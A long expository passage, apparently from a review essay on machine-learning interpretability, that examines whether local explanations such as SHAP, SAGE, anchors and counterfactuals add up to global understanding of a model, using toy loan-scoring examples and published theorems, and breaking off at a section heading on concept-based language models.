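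Conditional SHAP does not guarantee this unless the features are independent, because learning one feature changes the expected values of the others. In the earlier example with store cards, conditional SHAP gives the averaging lender's approved applicant 1/8 for the record and 1/8 for the card, though the model ignores the card. Interventional SHAP gives 1/4 and 0.

If an additive model has only yes/no features, two explanations are enough to predict its output on every possible input. One explains an applicant with every feature and the other an applicant with none, so together they give each feature's share when it is present and when it is absent. The only other number needed is the average output, which by completeness equals either applicant's score minus the sum of that applicant's shares. This is the best example of local explanations adding up to global understanding, but the user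 has to know that the model is additive. That condition is central to a theorem by Günther and colleagues about what many explanations can reveal.

When features interact, SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved. Bordt and von Luxburg write the result as

φi = fi + (1/2) Σ fij + (1/3) Σ fijk + … + (1/d) f12…d,

where fi is the feature's own effect, fij is its interaction with feature j, and so on. For the strict lender's approved applicant, each feature has an effect of 1/4 and the interaction adds another 1/4, so each share is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. For the averaging lender, the share of 1/4 consists entirely of the feature's own effect. For the lender who approves people with both features or neither, it is half of an interaction worth 1/2. A single SHAP value cannot distinguish these cases, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel out to give a feature a share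 of 0.

Bordt and von Luxburg solve this by reporting interactions separately, up to a chosen size. Reporting pairs is enough to recover any model without larger interactions, including all four lenders. With 20 features, each decision then requires 210 numbers instead of 20. Reporting interactions of every size would require more than a million, which is no shorter than a table of all the model's outputs.

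Whether pairs of features are enough depends on the model. On four small datasets, purely additive models were fairly accurate compared with more complicated ones, but a random forest trained on census data relied on interactions among many features. In a test on artificial data, the researchers could detect an interaction among seven features but could not measure it precisely with a realistic number of samples.

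### What happens to completeness when we average

Most reports of a model's overall behaviour use a bar chart with one number per feature. Completeness makes the average SHAP value useless as that number. The shares for each input sum to f(x) − E[f], which averages to E[f] − E[f] = 0 over the data, so the average shares sum to zero whatever the model does. In the table of lenders, each feature's average is itself zero, because its positive and negative shares cancel out.

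To avoid this, practitioners ignore the signs and average the sizes, E|φj(X)|, to get the aggregate SHAP value. These values no longer add up to a property of the output. For all four lenders, each feature's value is 1/4 and the total is 1/2, although the lenders' average scores range from 1/4 to 3/4. The total is at least the average distance between the score and its mean, but that distance also varies, from 1/4 for the averaging lender to 1/2 for the one who approves people with both features or neither. Someone who saw only the aggregate values could not tell any of the lenders apart.

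Medical researchers often use this measure. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, a study of children with sepsis, ranks features by aggregate SHAP value as part of its "global interpretation". *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, a hospital study, lists as a strength of SHAP that explanations can be "consistently aggregated across multiple predictions". The consistency that Lundberg and Lee proved concerns changes to the model and guarantees nothing about averages over patients.

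### Averaging the error instead

An average can keep its total if the quantity being divided does not average to zero. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose dividing up the model's predictive performance. Their method, SAGE, gives each group of features S the value

v(S) = E[ℓ(E[f], Y)] − E[ℓ(fS(XS), Y)],

where Y is the true outcome, ℓ measures the error of a prediction, and fS is the model's average output given only the features in S. The value of a group is thus how much it reduces the error compared with predicting the average for everyone. SAGE values are the Shapley values of this game, so they sum to the model's whole gain in predictive performance. They also equal the average, over all cases, of the SHAP values of the error.

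Suppose the strict lender is always right about who will repay, and we measure error by squared difference. Predicting 1/4 for everyone gives an average error of 3/16, and the model's error is zero, so SAGE divides a gain of 3/16 equally between the two features, giving each 3/32. If the lender who approves people with both features or neither were always right, each feature would get 1/8. But a lenient lender who was always right would have the same values as the strict one, because SAGE measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature, not in what way.

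Covert and colleagues tested whether the sum of the SAGE values for a group of features predicted how well a model retrained on that group would perform. The correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 on three tabular datasets, 0.86 on breast cancer data and 0.49 on images of digits. SAGE was among the best methods on every dataset, but a much simpler test, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy, had almost the same correlations. The comparison did not include aggregate SHAP values, the usual practice, so it does not show that SAGE is better than them. Explaining the error case by case and averaging the results took between a hundred and ten thousand times as many runs of the model as SAGE.

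SAGE can also credit a feature that the model never uses, if it is correlated with one the model does use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats this as a failure to measure what SAGE was meant to measure, but Covert and colleagues say that it may sometimes be desirable. In the store-card example, SAGE as they define it gives the card and the repayment record equal values. Their software avoids this by filling in missing features independently, as interventional SHAP does, but this means running the model on unrealistic cases. Sarpong and Commey warn about using any global Shapley score to decide which features to keep, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley axioms do not lead to a good selection.

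### A feature with no credit that determines every score

A more cautious use of aggregate SHAP values is to look only for features whose value is close to zero, on the assumption that the model does not need them. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that even this can fail. Its counterexample is a model with two features, where all the data lie on a ring. The first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every data point, yet the model's output on the ring depends on it.

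A smaller version is easy to check by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants by income and repayment record, each with three levels. Only four of the nine combinations occur, marked "real" in the table, and they are equally common.

| Income | Poor record | Fair record | Good record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | −1 (real) | 3 |
| Middle | 0 (real) | 0 | 0 (real) |
| High | −3 | 1 (real) | −3 |

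Among real applicants, income alone determines the score, which is −1, 0 or 1 for a low, middle or high income. The average score is 0. For the applicant with a high income and a fair record, interventional SHAP makes this calculation:

| Order | Income adds | Record adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 1 |
| Record first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 1 |

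The −1 in the first row comes from combinations of income and record that no real applicant has. When only the high income is fixed, SHAP draws the record from the whole dataset, and half the time this gives a poor or good record and a score of −3. Income also gets 0 for the other three real applicants, so its aggregate SHAP value is 0, while the record's is 1/2. All the shares satisfy completeness, but the aggregate values reverse the importance of income and record for real applicants.

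Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with an optimisation program, which chose the model's outputs for inputs outside the data so that the SHAP values on the data cancelled out. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exact cancellation, but it also does little to control what a model does with combinations of feature values it has never seen. A lender could choose those outputs deliberately to hide how its model behaves, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which Slack and others used this weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

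The proposed repair is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating and averaging the SHAP values. Each feature keeps its own distribution, but the links between features disappear, so the average now includes the combinations that SHAP already uses. In the example, income and record both get an aggregate value of 1/2 after shuffling. The lender would rightly keep income, but it would also keep the record, which makes no difference to any real applicant and affects the score only for some combinations that never occur.

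They prove that, for interventional SHAP, a feature has a value of zero at every point of this extended data exactly when the model ignores it there. The SHAP value equals Ai f − Bi f, where Ai f averages the model's outputs over groups that contain feature i, and Bi f averages them over groups that do not. Bi f never depends on feature i, so if the SHAP value is zero everywhere, Ai f does not depend on it either. The difficult step is to show that the averaging in Ai is reversible, which implies that if Ai f does not depend on the feature, neither does the model. This argument fails on the original data because Ai f also involves outputs for combinations of feature values outside that data.

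A second theorem covers values that are small but not zero. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a feature's aggregate value on the shuffled data is at most ε. Then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with an average squared error below d²ε, where d is the number of features. The same bound, with a small addition for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, the usual way of approximating SHAP values, even when KernelSHAP's values are not close to the true SHAP values.

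The bound is loose for models with many features. Always predicting 1/2 gives a squared error of at most 1/4, so with 48 features the theorem is informative only if ε is below about 0.0001. The theorem also averages the error over the shuffled data, and real cases may be a tiny part of that data. If all the features are strongly correlated, a function could match the model on almost all the shuffled data and still be badly wrong about real people.

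Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better ways to choose features and that they want to make an existing habit safer. They list ten recent scientific papers that use aggregate SHAP values, on subjects from drinking water to dementia. Most of these papers concentrate on the highest-ranked features and are careful about discarding the rest. The theorems do not help with interpreting the highest-ranked features, because they concern only what a small value means.

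### Explaining regions instead of points

Averages over a whole dataset mix cases that a model treats differently. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, propose dividing the data into regions where the same features matter and giving each region its own explanation. One of their test models has six independent features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. It outputs x1 + x2 if x6 is zero or negative and x3 + x4 if x6 is positive.

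When x6 is negative, x3 has no effect on the output unless x6 changes too, but its SHAP value is x3/4. This is because x3 comes before x6 in half the orders, when there is still an even chance that the second formula will apply. By the same reasoning, the SHAP value of x1 is 3x1/4. If x1 is 0.2 and x3 is 0.9, x3 has the larger SHAP value even though it is inactive, 0.225 against 0.15.

The R-LOCO method compares a predictor that uses all the features with others that each leave one out. For every case, it records how much the error grows without each feature. It then groups cases with similar records and uses each group's average as the explanation for every case in it. The next table shows how often the features truly active for a case came out as the most important, averaged over 50 runs. The scoring leaves out features such as x6 that only select the formula.

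| Method | Two linear formulas | Two curved formulas | Formulas with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| One explanation for all the data | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

SHAP did worse than a single explanation for the whole dataset, even with independent features. In SHAP's defence, its values compare a case with the average case, for which x3 may well matter. But this also means that users should not read the values as a list of the features the model uses in a particular case.

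The test models suit R-LOCO because they consist of separate regions. Amoukou and Brunel also tried two real datasets, on diabetes and Californian house prices, setting the most important features to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the house prices, it was best at finding the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better for the rest. Grouping the diabetes cases by their SHAP values did no better than SHAP alone, which counts against the idea that clusters of SHAP values reveal how a model divides its inputs.

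R-LOCO's regions can also be wrong. If the output is x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when it is negative, leaving out either feature increases the squared error by the same amount in both regions, so the method cannot tell the regions apart. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also recording whether the prediction rises or falls. The explanations also lack completeness, since they measure how much the error increases and do not add up to a case's score.

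### From reasons for each decision to a reason for all of them

Logic offers a more exact way to combine local explanations. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies models with yes/no features and yes/no decisions. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of features whose values guarantee it, whatever values the other features have. A contrastive reason is a set of features that could reverse the decision if they changed. For the strict lender's approved applicant, income and record together are a sufficient reason, and each alone is a contrastive reason.

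A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the decision for every input. Bassan and colleagues prove that the smallest such set is the smallest set that shares at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. If a set shared no feature with one of these reasons, the features in that reason could change and reverse the decision while everything in the set stayed the same. No change outside the set can reverse any decision if the set includes a feature from every local contrastive reason.

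The paper illustrates this with the contrastive reasons {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and gives the answer {2, 4}. No single feature belongs to all three sets, so the answer needs at least two. The example only shows what it means to include a feature from every set, because {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} would do equally well, whereas the paper proves that a real model has just one minimal global sufficient reason. If a model's answer were {2, 4}, its complete list of contrastive reasons would also contain {2} and {4} on their own.

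The theorem gives an exact way to get from local explanations to a global one, but it needs the contrastive reasons for all possible inputs. Leaving out even a few inputs could hide a feature that matters only for them. Each feature in the minimal set can reverse at least one decision by itself, so the set is only a list of the features that the model uses. The strict lender, the lenient lender and the one who approves people with both features or neither all have the same list, income and record, so it doesn't distinguish their rules.

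Starting from local explanations may not even be the easier route. Bassan and colleagues compare the difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient reason for one decision and for all decisions:

| Model | One decision | All decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

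Computer scientists believe that no method solves NP-complete or coNP-complete problems quickly in every case, and that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder still. The global task is therefore harder than the local one for linear models, but easier for trees and neural networks. In a linear model, the smallest sufficient set for one decision is easy to find because each feature's weight and value show how much it contributes. A global reason for the same model is harder to find because it has to work for every combination of values.

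For trees and networks, the difference arises because one decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, and finding the smallest may mean searching through them. There is only one minimal global reason, so an algorithm can find it by starting with all the features and removing unneeded ones in any order. The results differ for other questions. For example, checking whether a feature is necessary is easier locally than globally for a neural network.

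*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) extends the contrast to a wider family of reasons. It proves that the global versions have the kind of regular structure that lets SP-LIME choose cases efficiently, so algorithms can find them with guarantees even for neural networks. The local versions lack this structure and are hard to compute even in very simple settings. For these explanations, someone who wants the global answer and can run the model would often do better to compute it directly than to build it from local explanations.

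## The case that they do not, unless the model is known to be simple

In the version of their paper dated 30 November 2026, Günther and colleagues prove that several popular kinds of local explanation do not help a user predict a model's outputs on new inputs if the model could be any member of a rich class, such as all decision trees. Any finite number of these explanations reveals no more about those outputs than the explained scores alone would.

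### What an explanation has to rule out

The definition starts from what the user already knows. Let F be the set of models that the user considers possible. Once the user sees the score f(x0), only the models that give x0 the same score remain:

F_predict = { g in F : g(x0) = f(x0) }.

An explanation E(f, x0) can narrow this set to the models that would also have produced the same explanation:

F_explain = { g in F : g(x0) = f(x0) and E(g, x0) = E(f, x0) }.

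The test uses n other inputs drawn at random from the data. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, some model in F_predict gives these inputs scores that no model in F_explain can match. Otherwise it is uninformative. An earlier version of the paper compared how well the two sets could fit random labels. The new definition makes the negative results stronger, because any explanation that was informative by the old measure is also informative by the new one.

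Suppose the user knows only that the loan model's score is some function of the two yes/no features. The approved applicant scores 1 and has Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2, with a baseline of (0, 0). By completeness, an applicant with neither feature must score 0. Because the shares are equal, an applicant with only a steady income must score the same as one with only a clean record. The explanation is informative because it excludes a lender who looks only at income. It still allows the strict, lenient and averaging lenders, so the definition of informativeness is a weak one. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient.

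### Faithful but useless explanations

An explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful but excludes no models, as Günther and colleagues point out.

Gradients show how much depends on what the user already knows. Suppose the score is 2x, where x is income on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who knows that the model is linear needs only one score and the slope of 2 to work out all the others. But suppose the user knows only that the model stays within 0.01 of some linear function. The model

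2x − 0.003 sin(1000(x − 0.5))

never differs from 2x by more than 0.003, yet its slope at an income of 0.5 is 2 − 3 = −1. Someone relying on that slope would expect a higher income to lower the score, although any but the tiniest rise would increase it. Once such wiggles are possible, the gradient is uninformative, however small they are.

An explanation can also rule out some models without helping anyone predict anything. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above £30,000, and gives the same score to everyone who reaches the same endpoint, or leaf. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero rules out trees with a cut-off exactly at the applicant's income. But moving the cut-off by a penny produces a tree that is consistent with that gradient and almost certainly gives everyone else in a sample the same score as before.

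### Which explanations are informative, and for which models

The table summarises the main theorems. Depth is the largest number of tests a tree can apply to one case, and an anchor's precision is the share of cases in its region that get the same decision as the explained case.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope; any polynomial | A function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes; a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
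| Interventional SHAP | A tree of any depth; a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | No class studied | A tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual that need not be the closest | A tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function | A tree of limited depth; a function with a limited slope, if the user also sees the counterfactual's score |
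| Closest counterfactual | No class studied | A tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function |

The exceptions work because they guarantee something about a whole region. A 100% anchor fixes the decision for everyone in its region, and so do the sufficient reasons that Bassan and colleagues study. If a counterfactual is the closest one, everyone nearer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. Günther and colleagues note that, in practice, search programs look for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. Finding the closest counterfactual that changes a single feature also guarantees nothing about a whole region, because the search covers only a few lines through the input space.

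They prove no separate theorem for Integrated Gradients, but a similar argument applies to it. The method uses only the model's slopes along the line from the baseline to the input. If the features are continuous, a random case almost never lies on that line, so a sufficiently flexible model can keep the same attributions and score almost every other case differently.

### How a deep tree keeps its SHAP values

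SHAP may be easier to fool than its use of outputs from across the input space suggests. The interventional SHAP values for an applicant depend only on the model's average score and its scores for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, random applicants almost never share an exact value.

We can therefore change the model without changing the explained applicant's score or SHAP values. We can pick ten other applicants and choose any new score for each. We then draw a small box around each one, avoiding inputs that share a value with the explained applicant, and give everyone in the box the chosen score. If each box holds 0.1% of applicants and the new scores are 1 point higher than the old ones, the average rises by 0.01. Lowering the scores by 0.1 in some other region that holds 10% of applicants restores the average. A tree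 of unlimited depth can make all the splits these changes require.

The argument fails if every feature is yes/no, as the loan model showed. One continuous feature is generally enough to bring the problem back, because the tree can change scores within a narrow band of incomes and offset those changes in the scores of other applicants with the same yes/no features.

Limiting the depth helps because of completeness. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and Günther and colleagues construct a sample that needs all of them, so a tree that matches the sample cannot also adjust its average. Completeness lets the user calculate the true average by subtracting the sum of an applicant's SHAP values from that applicant's score. This rules out any tree that matches the sample but has the wrong average.

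This positive result has limited practical value because the proof needs a sample larger than the number of leaves. A boosted model that adds up 100 trees of depth 3 is equivalent to a single tree that could be 300 questions deep and have up to 2^300 leaves. Its depth is limited, so its SHAP values count as informative under the theorem, but nobody could collect a sample as large as the proof needs.

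Knowing that the model is additive is not enough either. SHAP recovers the height of each one-feature curve exactly, but only at the explained applicant's own values. If the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, one of them can jump near each of the other applicants' incomes by whatever amount produces the desired score, and the rest of the curve can be adjusted to restore its average. The dots in a dependence plot for such a model lie exactly on the curve, but joining them with a line assumes that the curve is smooth between them. Yes/no features leave no gaps to fill, so two explanations were enough for an additive model with only yes/no features.

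Even for a very simple class of models, explaining one case may not reveal how the model scores others if the features move together. In one of the paper's examples, two features are always equal, the model gives one score to each cell of a grid, and the user knows that the average score is zero. The SHAP values for a case depend on the cells in its row and column. Because the features are equal, all real cases lie on the diagonal, so those in other cells share neither its row nor its column, and their scores can change without affecting these SHAP values.

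### Any finite number of explanations

The result most relevant to global understanding covers many explanations at once. Suppose the user sees the scores and explanations of m randomly chosen cases. F_predict now contains the models that match all m scores, and F_explain contains those that also match all m explanations. Günther and colleagues prove that if a single explanation is uninformative for one of the rich classes, then m explanations together are also uninformative, for any finite m. For anchors, the proof requires that the anchors' regions do not overlap.

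The SHAP argument barely changes with 10,000 explained applicants. Inputs that exactly match any of them on some feature still make up a zero share of the population, so the tree can be as flexible as before on all other inputs. Completeness adds no information after the first explanation, because subtracting an applicant's SHAP values from their score gives the same average every time.

Overlapping anchors are an exception because a user can subtract one from another. Suppose one anchor covers incomes from £20,000 to £30,000, where the lender approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, and another covers incomes from £20,000 to £31,000, where the lender approves 1,000 of 1,100. The lender must have approved all 100 applicants between £30,000 and £31,000, so the user can derive a perfect anchor for that range from two imperfect ones.

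This theorem is a direct objection to the idea that many local explanations add up to an understanding of the whole model. Dependence plots and bar charts of SHAP values are calculated from a finite set of explanations. If that set is compatible with every possible pattern of scores on the next hundred applicants, no way of selecting, plotting or averaging the explanations can rule out any of those patterns. Günther and colleagues add that this limit applies even when the lender calculates every value exactly and wants to help.

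### Certainty and probability

The strongest objection is that users rarely need certainty. In the theorems, the model is chosen to fit a sample that has already been drawn, whereas a real lender chooses a model before the next applicants arrive.

An anchor might be right for 99% of the applicants in its region. Under the theorem, it is still uninformative if the model could be a tree of any depth, because the next ten applicants from the region could all be exceptions, although the chance of that is 1 in 10^20. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proposed a measure of local loss in 2024 that gives the same rule an error rate of only 1%. Both also co-wrote the paper on informativeness, and the two measures are hard to reconcile unless certainty matters.

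SHAP values can also carry statistical information that the definition ignores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, an applicant scores 0.97 and the SHAP values add up to 0.02. The average score is then 0.95, so at most 10% of applicants can score 0.5 or less, whatever the model. If the average were exactly 1, all but a zero share of applicants would have to score 1. That case is a small exception to the SHAP theorem, which Günther and colleagues state for trees with scores in a limited range. In both cases, the information comes from the sum of the SHAP values and not from how SHAP divides it among the features, so the lender could publish the average instead.

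Demanding certainty would also make ordinary testing worthless. After a million test runs on a tree of unlimited depth, other trees would match all million scores and score the next applicant differently. But if the model approves none of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants from some group, an auditor can be 95% confident that it approves fewer than 0.3% of that group, whatever the model's complexity.

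The theorems are still useful for comparison because they concern what explanations add to scores the user already has. A probabilistic defence of explanations would have to show that they add something. Günther and colleagues leave a high-probability version of their framework to future research.

The theorem by Bhattacharjee and colleagues on discarding features with small aggregate SHAP values is a positive result that does not assume the model is simple. SHAP values are bounded when the scores are, so a large random sample of explanations can, with high probability, estimate an aggregate value accurately. Finitely many local explanations can therefore support a global conclusion, but that conclusion covers only average error on data that includes unrealistic cases, and it carries some risk of being wrong.

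### When local and global scores conflict

Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, argue that a feature's global importance should equal the average of its local importance. They also require the same of any group of features. They would find it confusing if age were crucial to a model of loan repayment overall but irrelevant for every individual borrower.

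They prove that these two requirements conflict with a rule called marginal contribution importance (MCI), which gives each feature the largest contribution it makes to any group:

MCI(i) = max over S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

MCI is designed for features that duplicate one another, such as height in centimetres and height in inches. Shapley's rule divides the credit between the two, while MCI gives each full credit.

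In a small example of the conflict, half the applicants reach the full value of 1 with either feature alone, while the other half need both.

| Applicants | Value of income alone | Value of record alone | Value of both | MCI for income | Shapley value for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second half | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Global, using average values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

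The average of the local MCI scores is 1, but the global MCI score is 1/2, because the largest contribution comes from a different group of features in each half. Shapley values avoid this conflict because they average contributions instead of choosing the largest. SAGE, which averages SHAP values of the error, meets both requirements. Harel and colleagues conclude that consistent scores across settings are impossible, but their theorem shows only that MCI cannot provide them. Consistent scores can still be wrong, as in the earlier example, where income determined every real applicant's score but income's local and aggregate SHAP values were all 0.

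Another theorem in the paper concerns the difference between explaining a model and explaining the data. Suppose a lasso model and a ridge regression model are trained on two identical features. Lasso favours using few features and puts all the weight on one of them, while ridge favours small weights and divides the weight equally. The models make the same predictions, but the features differ in importance between them, so the two sets of scores cannot both describe the features' importance in the world. Conditional SHAP avoids this disagreement because it depends only on outputs for real cases, but it does so by crediting a feature that the lasso model ignores.

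Caraker and colleagues find a similar problem when developers retrain a model. If two strongly correlated features are interchangeable, some equally good models will rank one higher and some the other, so a ranking that always puts them in the same order must be wrong about some of the models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they find unstable importance rankings in 68%. Averaging SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking much more stable, but it leaves some features tied. The instability matters for claims about the data or about a type of model, but not for a bank that wants to understand the one model it uses.

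### How simple trained models are

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that a customer who receives an explanation cannot take for granted that the bank's model is ordinary, though a bank may well be unlikely to use a strange one. They are answering the objection that nobody trains a model by drawing boxes around ten applicants and choosing their scores. Their negative theorems would matter less if ordinary training reliably produced smooth, simple functions.

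They trained three models on a standard heart-disease dataset and compared one patient's SHAP value for age with those of the 50 most similar patients.

| Model | SHAP values for age among similar patients | Effect of changing only the patient's age |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 100 trees of unlimited depth | Positive for some and negative for others, even at almost the same age | Not shown |
| Boosted model, 100 trees of depth 3 | Appear to rise with age | Predicted risk falls with age |
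| Additive model, 300 trees that each ask one question | All on one curve | Follows the curve exactly |

The boosted model is the most worrying case because its plot looks orderly. The plot shows only the share for age, but changing the patient's age can also change the shares for other features, such as chest pain during exercise. A doctor might assume from the plot that the model would give this patient a higher risk at an older age, but it would not.

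These examples show that standard software can produce the problem without anyone intending it, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose individual patients from one dataset to illustrate particular failures. Other studies, including Bordt and von Luxburg's experiments with additive models, give mixed evidence. Günther and colleagues cite work on image classifiers, where gradients tend to look like noise unless training has made the model robust to small changes in its input. This fits their theorem about slopes that change too fast, although the theorem covers only tabular data.

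The theorems are about what the user knows about the model, which is not quite the same as how simple it is. They apply to every model in the class, including the simplest. If the strict lender's rule used exact incomes and debts, with one cut-off for each, its SHAP values would still be uninformative to someone who knew only that the model was some decision tree. Because the proofs do not measure the complexity of individual models, they support the paper's broader conjecture about simple models but do not fully establish it.

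### Adding a guarantee about a region

If users don't know how a model behaves on similar inputs, the lender can tell them. In the explanation-cards paper, Günther and colleagues propose attaching a region to each explanation and stating what stays the same inside it.

Their credit example uses a decision tree trained on German loan data. The applicant has no savings and would get the loan by saving 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this also holds for higher savings as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of dependants could reverse the decision. A counterfactual that includes the region where it holds is informative even if the model could be any continuous function, because it fixes the decision for many applicants instead of one.

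The lender states how far each feature's SHAP value can vary within the region. Completeness turns these limits into a limit on the score. If an applicant scores 0.7 and each of three SHAP values varies by at most 0.05 from the applicant's, everyone in the region must score between 0.55 and 0.85. The paper proves that SHAP values with sufficiently tight limits are informative. But the proof uses only the resulting range of scores, so a lender who published the score, the region and the range without any SHAP values would give the user the same guarantee.

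Another theorem in the paper makes better use of the SHAP values. It uses the variance of each feature's SHAP value among cases in the region that have the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most ε for each of d features, some additive model approximates the original model within the region with an average squared error of at most d²ε.

For the strict lender, the SHAP value of income is either 3/8 or 1/8 among people with a steady income, so its variance is 1/64. The variance is the same among people without one. With two features, the theorem gives a maximum error of 4/64, or 1/16, which equals the error of the theorem's additive model. The maximum error is 1/4 for the lender who approves people with both features or neither, and 0 for the averaging lender, whose model is already additive.

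A collection of SHAP values can therefore help show whether a model is simple enough in some region for its SHAP plots to be trustworthy. In practice, this check relies on estimates. In the heart-disease example, the researchers calculate the SHAP values of 50 similar patients in a region spanning ages 29 to 62. They then vary each patient's age and draw lines around the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. If they are close together, the results are reassuring about those 50 patients but do not guarantee how the model treats everyone else in the region.

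## The case for reading or testing the model directly

A lender that guarantees how its model behaves in some region of inputs must already have studied the model there, so customers might prefer the results of that study to SHAP values with stated limits. The lender could also choose a model that people can read in full. If it uses a neural network instead, researchers can try to trace the computation inside it.

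### An explanation that matches everywhere

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin argues against relying on post-hoc explanations. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be the model in another form, and the lender could use it instead of the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it disagrees with the model on 10% of cases and nobody knows which ones, users cannot fully trust any of its answers.

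An explanation can match a model's outputs almost perfectly and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so a second model that uses race could closely match the first one's predictions. Using the second model to explain the first would then wrongly attribute predictions to race, which the first model never uses. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to assess defendants.

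The argument works best against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A statement about part of a model, such as the strict lender's rule about blemished records, can be correct without being equivalent to the model. Rudin separately objects that correct but incomplete explanations can omit too much to be useful. In one example, a photograph of a husky has almost the same heat map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The heat maps show which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses that part.

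Rudin's alternative is to restrict the model's structure before training, for example by allowing only a few rules. Rudin calls it a myth that this must reduce accuracy, at least for data whose columns already have clear meanings. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that a list of three rules about age and past offences predicts rearrest equally well. Using more factors also gives staff more chances to make clerical mistakes. If they enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

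In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Rudin's team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again, and a readable model makes this process easier. A benchmark that compares algorithms on fixed data would not measure this benefit.

Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and all of it is several years old. In later tests, additive models did well on much tabular data but poorly on the bird-identification task in *InstaSHAP*. Rudin's claim is therefore more convincing for credit records than for photographs, although she argues that image models can also have some readable structure without losing accuracy.

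### The pneumonia model

A well-known example of a readable model exposing a danger comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same records produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

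The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment brought their death rate below the average. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home would have withheld the care that kept them alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

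Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a generalised additive model that also allowed some pairs of features to interact:

log-odds of death = b + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj).

Training determines the shape of each function fj, which can be plotted as a curve. Each fij covers a pair of features and can be plotted as a coloured grid. Together the plots show the whole model, so a doctor who has seen them all has seen everything that affects the prediction. The terms for asthma and chronic lung disease both lowered the predicted risk. An expert can remove or redraw such a term and know exactly how the change will affect every patient's score.

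This model ranked patients by risk at least as accurately as a random forest, scoring about 0.86 compared with about 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A SHAP plot of an opaque model might also have shown negative values for asthma. The doctor would then have had to check whether the model gave patients lower scores for having asthma, because a feature's SHAP values can differ from its effect on the model's score, as they did for age in Günther and colleagues' heart-disease example.

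Reading a model does not reveal what causes the patterns it has learned. The curves showed the asthma effect, but it took someone who knew how hospitals treated these patients to recognise the cause. Correlated features can also mislead a reader. In the store-card example, the record and the card always go together, so a model that gives the record one point scores every applicant the same as a model that gives half a point to each. Both models are easy to read, but a reader should not conclude from the second that store cards make people more likely to repay.

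### A language model built around concepts

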